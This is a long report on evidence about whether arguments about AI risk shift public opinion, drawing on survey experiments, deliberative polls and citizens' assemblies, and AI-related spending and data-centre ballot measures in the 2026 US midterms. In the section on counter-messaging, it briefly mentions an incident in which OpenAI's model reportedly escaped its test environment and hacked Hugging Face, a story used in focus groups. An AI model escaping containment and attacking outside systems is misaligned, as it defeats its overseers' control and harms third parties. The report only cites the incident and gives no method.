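Among people shown no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, so the pessimistic message changed the answer of roughly one person in fifteen, on balance. This is good evidence that a short political message can affect support for government action in general.

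The evidence on specific policies gives less reason to hope that arguments can steer public money. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. This suggests people were responding more to the subject being raised than to the argument. The list of nine policies did not include research on making AI safe. The optimistic and balanced statements raised support for the closest option, tax credits and subsidies for innovation, by about 3 to 4 points.

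People who see AI as dangerous also prefer safety-first policies more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Proposals that put safety first won about 12 points more often than those that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among people who thought AI risky. Because they randomised the proposals but not people's beliefs about risk, their results cannot show that making someone more afraid of AI would lead them to choose safety. Cautious people might both fear AI and prefer strict rules.

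Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans supported six measures, including safety testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, a campaign could persuade people that AI could cause extinction without adding much support for these measures.

### When the other side replies

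Most of these experiments give people one message and ask their opinion immediately afterward. Outside an experiment, AI companies and their allies would reply to that message, often by arguing that AI will create prosperity or that caution will let China win.

Of these tests, the balanced statement used by Battiston and colleagues comes closest to hearing both sides. It raised demand for intervention by 4 points, whereas averaging the effects of the optimistic and pessimistic arguments would predict about 2. The optimistic arguments therefore did not cancel out the pessimistic ones, although the 2-point difference could be due to chance. One-sided statements mostly weakened people's existing views. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. Competing messages may therefore make opinion more moderate rather than more polarized.

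Participants in the Engagious focus groups were hard to win over to AI, and did not believe many of the promises about health, food and economic growth in a "techno-optimistic" script. But Engagious, a consultancy, was looking for an effective message in favour of safety rules, and an AI company would presumably write a better script.

The focus groups also suggest that events persuade people more than experts do. In July the researchers warned participants about catastrophic risks by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's model escaping its test environment and hacking Hugging Face, and found a "sizable persuasive effect". This is plausible, since most participants had not heard of the incident. But the researchers had also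 changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so the story may not explain the whole effect.

There is less evidence on the argument about China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early randomised test of messages about a US–China arms race. Most of the messages had little effect, but one reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. More recently, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The pollster described the trade-off in a sentence, which is a mild test compared with months of advertising.

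### Weeks later

The Harvard audience answered the second poll about an hour after the first, and participants in the headline experiments answered almost immediately. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then, the groups shown different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred.

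A survey of this size could easily miss a remaining difference of 2 or 3 points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the original 6.7. A lot had also happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. Battiston and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that the effects of messages that bring a subject to mind fade faster than the effects of messages that teach people facts. The effect of an hour-long talk on how AI works might therefore last longer than that of a politician's three paragraphs. Nobody knows whether the Harvard talk's effect did, because Kestin and Soares report no later poll.

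Repeating the arguments might make up for their effects fading, as Hou and colleagues suggest it could for the way writers describe AI. The best reason to doubt this is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, with little effect. Economic policy is probably more familiar than AI risk, though, so people may have started with firmer views on it.

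Velez also concludes that experiments which make people sit through a persuasive conversation probably exaggerate how much persuasion happens in ordinary life. The same problem affects research on AI risk. Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 to take part and excluded those who failed a reading test, whereas most people who come across an article on AI risk can stop reading after the headline.

### Priorities and action

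There is very little evidence on whether hearing the arguments moves AI up people's list of priorities, because nearly all of these experiments measure opinions about AI alone. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other issues, but in their article they analyse only how people rated the risks and benefits of AI.

Rankings of different AI risks are more common, and extinction ranks low in them. In the Clearer Thinking study, superintelligence came 13th of 16 even though participants had just read a description of how it might end all life on earth. Its exact rank means little, because the results in the middle of the list were so close. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. Each person saw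 four messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who include campaigners who favour talking about everyday harms, wrote the messages themselves. The low score for existential risk is still informative because it held across nearly all age groups and other parts of the public. But the method only compares messages with each other, so even the highest-scoring message might move nobody to act. The lowest-scoring one might strongly move a few people, which could matter more to a campaign that needs volunteers or donors. In focus groups, the same researchers found that people worried about their jobs rarely connected this worry to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

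People's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they will do. Battiston and colleagues let participants choose a petition and then gave them a link to sign it on Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign, but only around 3% of the sample did. Putting the link at the end of the survey probably reduced the number of signatures, though signing took just a few clicks. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment does not show whether any message changed the number who signed. None of these experiments tracked donations or contact with legislators, which take more effort than signing a petition.

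## What people choose after study and discussion

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies give people a weekend or more to study a subject and discuss it, while an hour-long talk leaves little time for either. People who attended these events on AI have mostly become more favourable to it, but the organisers have rarely asked them about research funding. Researchers can also estimate informed preferences from ordinary surveys.

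### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. Organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the news site Democracy Technologies. A typical example is the forum on chatbots that the lab ran with Facebook's owner, Meta, in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the forum's 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

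1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,082 people and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. 1,357 said yes.
2. YouGov assigned 968 of these people to the forum and the other 389 to a control group, who would answer both surveys but not take part in the discussions.
3. An advisory committee checked the briefing material, which gave arguments for and against each proposal.
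4. Participants spent a weekend discussing the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened if anyone was uncivil.
5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views, who answered them in front of all the participants.
6. The 393 people who took part answered the survey again, as did 238 people in the control group.

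Comparing participants with a control group can greatly change the estimated effect of taking part. One proposal would have let people use chatbots in their relationships without telling the other person. German participants' support for it fell by only about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while support in the German control group fell by almost 0.6 points over the same period. The estimated effect of taking part is the difference between these changes, an increase in support of about 0.45 points.

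Participants in a deliberative poll answer the survey individually and don't have to agree. Members of a citizens' assembly are also randomly selected, but they make policy recommendations together, as the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* explains. Making recommendations lets them propose ideas the organisers had not thought of. However, joint recommendations are a poor measure of how many people changed their minds, and members may go along with ones they don't much like.

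### Small changes on most questions

The 2023 forum changed fewer opinions than one might expect. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, making 144 comparisons. Thirty showed a statistically significant difference, while about seven would be expected to by chance. Only four of the 30 were in the United States. The largest American change was a 0.6-point drop in support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user.

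Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions matter too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is a fair point. If a weekend of discussion doesn't change people's views, an ordinary poll on the same question was probably a good guide to informed opinion.

Some apparent changes come from people forming an opinion for the first time. In November 2025 the lab and Meta held another forum, in which 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that support for letting governments decide how people may use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%. Opposition fell by only about two points, while the share with no opinion dropped from 11% to 3%. The average rating hardly moved. Most of the rise in support could therefore have come from people who had been undecided, rather than from opponents who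 changed their minds.

Other views did change. The share who wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules for the glasses rose from 63% to 80%, and support for having no rules in public fell from 36% to 24%.

### More favourable to AI

Stanford's forums with Meta also asked participants whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. The share who thought so rose in all ten national groups that the lab lists for 2023 to 2025, five of which are shown here.

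| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Spain, 2023 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The Americans of 2025 were less positive after their discussions than the Americans of 2023 had been before theirs. Whatever happened in the two years between the forums seems to have lowered opinion by more than a weekend of study raised it. (The lab's text puts the fall between the two "after" figures at 9.7 points, but the figures themselves give 7.2.)

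Participants may have become more positive for reasons other than learning. In 2023 the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys, so some may have come to like AI by trying it. The lab's 2025 report compares the initial views of participants and the control group, but it doesn't compare how their views changed, so it can't show how much of that year's nine-point rise was due to the forum.

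Learning about AI doesn't necessarily move people's opinions in one direction, because the effect also depends on what they study. These participants discussed consumer products, whereas the Harvard audience heard about human extinction and became more worried.

Participants also still had large gaps in their knowledge of AI after the weekend. In the 2025 forum, the share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%. But only 47% could answer a question about how AI models learn, up from 40%, and 13% knew what kind of data language models use, barely more than before. People can sensibly decide who should control a pair of glasses without knowing this, but they would have more trouble judging which research might make an AI system safe.

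### Who takes part

A deliberative poll is supposed to start with a random sample, but YouGov recruited for the 2023 forum from panels that people choose to join. Only 9.4% of those it interviewed across the four countries took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and concluded that the findings apply to each country's general population.

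This claim is too strong, because weighting on those characteristics can't correct for an interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Four months later, Pew Research Center found that only 23% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. The questions were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

People who had used chatbots and people who had not mostly held similar views, moved in the same direction and ended up closer together, although non-users were generally more cautious. The forum therefore probably exaggerated support for some proposals but got the direction of change right.

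The control group only partly solves the problem of self-selection. Its members had also said they were interested, so they resemble the people YouGov invited. But about 60% of the invited Americans never took part, and those who did may have been more open to changing their minds. A stricter analysis would compare everyone invited, including those who never took part, with the whole control group.

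Assemblies that meet in person take even more time. The EPFL AI Center (2025) organised one on AI in French-speaking Switzerland with researchers at the University of Geneva, and it lasted four full days. The organisers wanted a panel as representative as practical constraints allowed. People with small children or weekend jobs will find it harder to attend, and paying them does not always fix that.

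### The Belgian citizens' panel

In early 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 citizens to spend three weekends discussing how AI should develop in Europe. It had sent 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). Participants rated several statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree) at the start and the end. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, gives the average scores.

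| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of artificial intelligence worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| It is a threat to the employment sector | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| It will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

These changes are large for a scale of this length, but there was no control group. The employment score is also hard to reconcile with the members' joint text, which warns of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Perhaps they thought governments could prevent the damage, or perhaps the statement was too vague for the score to mean much.

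The members became less worried but still wanted stricter rules. They were surprised that the European Union's AI Act treats deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as a low risk, and asked for them to be classed as high risk.

Researchers who attended the sessions thought the organisers had steered the discussions. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, report that the panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business, but none from trade unions or digital rights campaigns. The organisers gave members no briefing material at the start, but did hand out a list of books, films and television series, including books by the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of DeepMind, and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. Most seriously, they allege that the organisers became concerned about how critical of AI members were in the early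 sessions and changed the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. If so, part of the rise in trust may reflect that decision.

Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel served to build support for existing EU policy, which they think big technology companies had heavily influenced. The evidence for this is mixed. The members called for more investment in European AI, as the EU was already doing. But they criticised the AI Act, and Press Club Brussels reported that the Act did not yet closely reflect their concerns about deepfakes and AI's environmental impact. The organisers had also let the members choose which themes to discuss, and seem to have had more influence on the panel's mood than on its conclusions.

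### Briefings and questions

Supporters of deliberative polling have a better answer to the charge of steering than the Belgian organisers did. They ask outsiders to check the material, give arguments for and against every proposal, and invite experts who disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, helped check the briefings for a November 2025 forum on AI agents, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants can also report bias. At the forum on AI glasses, 20% of them agreed that the discussion software, which is meant to be neutral, sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

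Organisers could directly test how much a briefing's author influences participants. Two organisations with opposing views, such as an AI company and a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, would each write a briefing, and each participant would read one of them, chosen at random. If the two sets of participants reached similar conclusions, the choice of author would matter less than critics fear.

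However, a balanced briefing can't make up for a question that is too narrow. Participants in the forum on glasses could choose between control by users, companies, governments or the AI itself, but they couldn't say that the money would be better spent on making AI safe. Petit and Oleart similarly criticise the Belgian panel because its task assumed that AI would continue to develop.

The main deliberations on AI since 2023 have covered these subjects.

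| Deliberation | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots should behave |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, November 2023 | 11 | AI in general, alongside the government's AI Safety Summit |
| Belgian government, February–April 2024 | 60 | How AI should develop in Europe |
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | A Colorado law on automated decisions |
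| Meta and Stanford, November 2025 | 319 in the US | AI glasses and data sharing |
| Six companies and Stanford, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | What AI agents should be allowed to do |

None of these events had participants rank AI risk against problems such as disease or climate change, or divide a research budget. The People's Panel, run by the campaign group Connected by Data, was also too small to measure a change in opinion. Together, the events provide a good deal of evidence about how people want AI products to behave, but almost none about how much they would spend on AI safety research.

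### What the sponsors did

Companies have published the results of these forums but have not shown that they acted on them. After the 2023 forum, Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) described public feedback as complementing what the company hears from experts and others when it develops policy. The forum on AI agents involved Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wanted safeguards for medical and financial ones, such as user approval before an agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises these findings and expresses hope that the event will be a blueprint for more discussion, but names no product or policy that any of the companies changed.

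If a company added an approval step, it would be hard to know whether the forum was the reason, since the step is also an obvious precaution against lawsuits. A company could show that a forum had influenced it by publishing its plans beforehand and explaining afterwards what it had changed.

Governments have not clearly done better. Belgium's organisers presented the panel's conclusions to politicians and companies in May 2024, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). But the EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so the panel was too late to affect it. The members knew that their work might lead to no action, and one of their four introductory requests was for politicians to follow it up.

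Unusually, the Colorado poll dealt with a specific law. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that participants discussed proposals in the state's act on AI systems that help make decisions about people, in areas such as work, health care and housing. The state has since replaced the act with a narrower one (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). Participants didn't decide the outcome, but legislators didn't necessarily ignore the poll, since companies, courts and federal officials can also put pressure on a state law.

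Supporters reply that these assemblies are meant to advise. Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the assembly was not meant to replace legislators. A few dozen unelected people should probably not be able to bind a parliament. Deliberation does sometimes affect important decisions. For example, a deliberative poll contributed to a change in Mongolia's constitution. It seems to have more influence when a government wants advice on a decision it has not yet made.

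### Citizens and research agendas

The Belgian panel came closest to a view on research spending. It wanted substantial investment in the use of AI for science, and more resources for universities and research centres so that researchers would stay in Europe. Most of this spending would make AI more capable or more widely used. The panel also wanted more money for detecting foreign deepfakes, which is closer to research on preventing harm. It named no sums and did not say what should be cut, so its recommendations don't show which of these it would have put first.

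Citizens have had a more direct role in other fields. In 2015, the organisers of the Dutch National Research Agenda invited anyone in the Netherlands to submit questions for science and received about 11,700. Expert panels grouped these into 140 broader questions, and the Dutch research council has since funded projects under the agenda. Because experts decided both how to combine the questions and which projects were good enough to fund, it is difficult to tell whether the public's priorities differed from theirs.

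Medicine has better evidence. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a disease. Crowe and colleagues (2015) compared the treatments in these priorities with those in registered British clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities, but 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. Patients and clinicians were more interested than researchers in treatments such as physical therapy, psychological help and education.

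Some of the gap must be due to money, since a company can patent a drug but not an exercise class. The clinicians in the groups are experts too, so the figures don't isolate what patients alone would choose. Still, they suggest that people outside research can want a substantially different agenda. It is less clear whether this carries over to AI risk, because patients know what it is like to live with their disease, while nobody has lived through the catastrophes that much AI safety research is meant to prevent.

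### Estimating an informed vote

Deliberation is expensive, and it covers only the people who attend. The statistical alternative uses an ordinary survey that records how people vote, who they are and how much they know. In its simplest form, with one personal characteristic, the model is

P = Φ(a + bx + ck + dxk)

where P is the probability that someone votes for a candidate or policy, x is the characteristic (income, for example) and k is knowledge, from 0 to 1. The function Φ turns the sum in brackets into a probability. The researcher uses the survey to estimate a, b, c and d, then sets k to 1 for everybody, leaves x as it is, and calculates the result again. The last term, dxk, lets knowledge affect different kinds of people differently. Without it, the model would assume that learning moves everybody in the same direction.

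Suppose 1,000 voters are deciding whether to move money from other AI research to safety research. Half are office workers and half are manual workers.

| | Office workers | Manual workers |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed people | 250 | 100 |
| Less-informed people | 250 | 400 |
| Support among the well informed | 70% | 35% |
| Support among the less informed | 40% | 45% |
| Support in the whole group now | 55% | 43% |
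| Estimated support if all were well informed | 70% | 35% |

At present 490 of the 1,000 support the proposal, so it fails. If everyone voted like the well-informed people in their own group, 525 would support it and it would pass. Support changes by 30 points among less-informed office workers and by 10 points in the opposite direction among less-informed manual workers, so total support rises by only 3.5 points.

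The example also shows why it is not enough to ask only well-informed people. Of the 350 well-informed voters, 60% support the proposal, but most of them are office workers. The method gives manual workers their full weight, which brings the estimate down to 52.5%.

The political scientist Larry Bartels applied this method in *Uninformed Votes* (1996) to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He measured knowledge by how well informed each respondent seemed to the interviewer. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Much but not all of this difference cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

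In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels later put the average gap between the actual and the fully informed popular vote at three points. This is compatible with the earlier figures because Republicans held the White House before five of the six elections, so the advantages for incumbents and for Democrats usually worked in opposite directions. The evidence of a gap was strong in the four elections from 1980 to 1992. Three points is enough to change the winner of a close election, but not of a landslide like 1984.

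Scott Althaus extended the method from votes to policy opinions. He found that gaps in knowledge can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would without them.

### What knowledge stands in for

These estimates can be wrong because well-informed people differ from others in ways the survey does not record. They may be more interested in politics, read different newspapers or have different friends. If office workers who follow the news support safety research because their friends do, teaching other office workers the same facts won't change their votes, but the model would still predict that it would.

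Results also depend on how researchers deal with this problem. Sekhon used matching, which compares well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise as similar as possible. In established democracies, poorly informed people voted much like well-informed people, but in new democracies being poorly informed made a serious difference to how people voted. The finding for established democracies casts doubt on Bartels's larger effects for the United States, though matching can't account for unrecorded differences either.

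Deliberative polling avoids part of the problem because the same people answer before and after they learn. *Knowledge and Collective Preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) applied both methods to one sample. Both indicated that knowledge strongly affects individuals' preferences on a range of policies but modestly affects the overall balance of opinion, because individual changes partly cancel out. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. For instance, social pressure during discussion can sway people, but it can't explain a pattern in a survey they answered beforehand.

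General political knowledge may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gilens (2005), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used surveys and randomised experiments to show that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the budget goes on foreign aid, change people's political judgements in ways that measures of general knowledge do not adequately capture.

An estimate for AI would therefore need a survey that tests relevant facts, such as the size of current budgets and how well developers can control their systems. Even then, setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum would partly give them the enthusiasm of people who work with AI. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling a random half of respondents the facts before asking all of them to divide a fixed research budget. Someone would still have to decide which facts to include.

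## The 2026 US midterms as a test of voting on AI

In the US elections of 3 November 2026, groups for and against strict AI regulation spent more than $70 million on congressional races. Voters also decided 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and many other online services. The results were bad for the AI industry, but they are weak evidence that people chose their representatives because of AI. No ballot included a question about funding for safety research.

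### The money and the advertisements

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the best-known network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws on AI.

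Public First, its main rival, wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced systems. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers gave to the network's super PACs. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the AI industry.

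By 6 November the industry's side had spent $27.9 million, and the three groups that favour regulation and their allies had spent $44.4 million, according to Gage. The writer Molly White's tracker puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Leading the Future was therefore outspent despite its early lead. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no new donations between July and September, and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. The group finished with more than $20 million unspent.

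Sledge counts $50.7 million in spending on primaries by the two main networks, of which $21.3 million was spent for or against Alex Bores, a Democrat running in New York's 12th District who had co-written a state law on AI. Leading the Future, the industry's network, attacked him and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so voters who wanted AI regulated could choose either man. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, which means the industry's network defeated Bores but got another supporter of regulation.

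People who saw the two networks' advertisements learned little about AI from them. The networks spent more than $50 million on television and digital advertising in nearly 50 races, but the advertisements largely avoided the subject (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Presumably the networks' strategists thought other subjects would win more votes.

Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and the Democratic Party did campaign on AI. A party can't privately tell a super PAC what to say, so it publishes suggested messages on its website for outside groups to use. Hashim and colleagues report that the committee in charge of Democratic House campaigns mentioned AI and data centres in these messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising by spending, just behind foreign policy.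 *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that Democrats had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races.

The party's favourite attack was that Republicans had "backed a bill to give data center developers $80b in tax breaks", a complaint about who gets public money. An advertisement in Montana dealt much more directly with AI risk in the narrow sense. In it, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

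### Race by race

The table gives the main general-election contests that involved AI money.

| Race | Who the AI groups supported or opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future backed Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed her | Buckhout lost |
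| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First backed Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th, Ohio 7th, Pennsylvania 7th, California 11th | Public First backed the Democrats Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener | All four won |
| Texas 9th, Texas 35th, Alabama 2nd | Public First backed the Republicans Alex Mealer, Carlos De La Cruz and Rhett Marques | All three lost |
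| Nebraska, Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Ohio, Senate | Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed Jon Husted (R) | Husted lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Guardrails Alliance backed Abdul El-Sayed (D); Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, backed Mike Rogers (R) | El-Sayed won |

The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general-election race. Stan reports that Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million there, although Gage found only $3.2 million in official records. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won. This race is one of the better cases for saying that someone lost a seat because of AI. But Democrats also won that night in Kansas and Texas, which people had long considered out of reach, so Graham might have lost anyway.

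El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election, tied it to jobs and the cost of living, and proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His victory shows that a candidate can campaign on this and win a Senate seat in a competitive state, at least in a very good year for Democrats, but it doesn't show that the proposal won him any votes.

### Why a win rate proves little

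Political groups often announce how many of their candidates won, but a group can have a high win rate without changing any votes. If it gives a little money to 100 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, about 95 of them will win even if the money has no effect.

A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divides the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

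The results of groups on the other side of the AI debate need the same scrutiny. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed Husted, so there were ten candidates in total. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. The wave doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to stop Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, and Husted still lost. Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million for all its races, so it is hard to believe that the small part it spent in Ohio decided the result.

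Public First's results offer a rough test, because the network pursued the same aims by backing candidates from both parties. In the races above, all four of its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the network's support did.

A fairer measure would compare each candidate with how similar candidates did in similar districts. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, mentions an analysis of roughly this kind, which found that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The article suggests that by November Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try a new message. If so, the comparison would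 make the message look less effective than it was, just as backing favourites makes a super PAC look more effective.

### What the data-centre measures decided

The side opposed to development won 40 of the 41 local contests. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have supported or made way for construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement. Hashim wrote the morning after the vote that over 30 measures restricting data centres had passed, but Mills's count is fuller. Nearly half of the contests were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large developers who want tax breaks.

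These places are not a random sample of America, because campaigners are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many people already dislike a project, much as super PACs pick likely winners. But national opinion also turned against data centres. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 65% of voters supported building data centres across the country in March 2025 and 14% opposed it. By April 2026, about 36% supported it and 53% opposed it.

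Change Research also tested whether the word "AI" was responsible for the opposition to data centres. Some respondents read that data centres power technologies such as artificial intelligence, while others read only that they store and process data. Opposition was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second. This small difference suggests that most of the opposition had other causes, but the experiment can't rule out that people already thought of AI when they heard of data centres.

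Researchers disagree about which local complaint matters most. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists electricity rates, water and jobs, and finds these worries in both parties. Reason puts electricity prices first. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from the Salata Institute, a climate institute at Harvard, reports that expectations about quality of life in the community shaped people's support for data centers more than any other factor. These expectations could involve noise, traffic, a spoiled view or a general feeling that outsiders are taking over.

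Wider fears about AI probably played some part. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek's panel that these fears affected how people saw the buildings, but cautioned against dismissing their objections about bills and water as irrational. A yes-or-no vote on a ban doesn't show whether residents were worried about human extinction or noise at night.

A local ban does little about catastrophic risk if the developer builds in the next county, but many bans together might do more. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. Voters thinking about their electricity bills could therefore slow AI more than campaigns about extinction have. Policy would then change without the change of opinion that safety campaigners hope for, and the bans would still not fund any research.

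### Whether AI moved votes for Congress

The best-known evidence that AI mattered to voters is an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that more people said this about government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Voters could rate several issues this highly, so the 56% doesn't contradict the polls in which almost nobody put AI first.

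CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed having a data centre built in their community, and that most of those opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For these voters, dislike of data centres did not outweigh party loyalty. Some of them may not have had to choose between the two, since politicians in both parties had become more sceptical of data centres. These politicians included Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost his race.

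Democrats led by 21 points among battleground voters on AI data centres in a poll for the campaign group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power wants politicians to take up the issue, so it has a reason to publicise a large lead. When a party is winning nearly everywhere, voters may also say they trust it on data centres because they have already decided to vote for it. The lead would mean more if it were clearly larger than the party's lead on other issues.

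Campaigns' behaviour is better evidence that AI mattered somewhat. Hashim and colleagues argue that professionals with access to private polling chose to spend money on the issue. Yet Republican and Democratic operatives told the New York Post just before the election that messages against data centres were performing poorly, and some candidates had begun to drop them.

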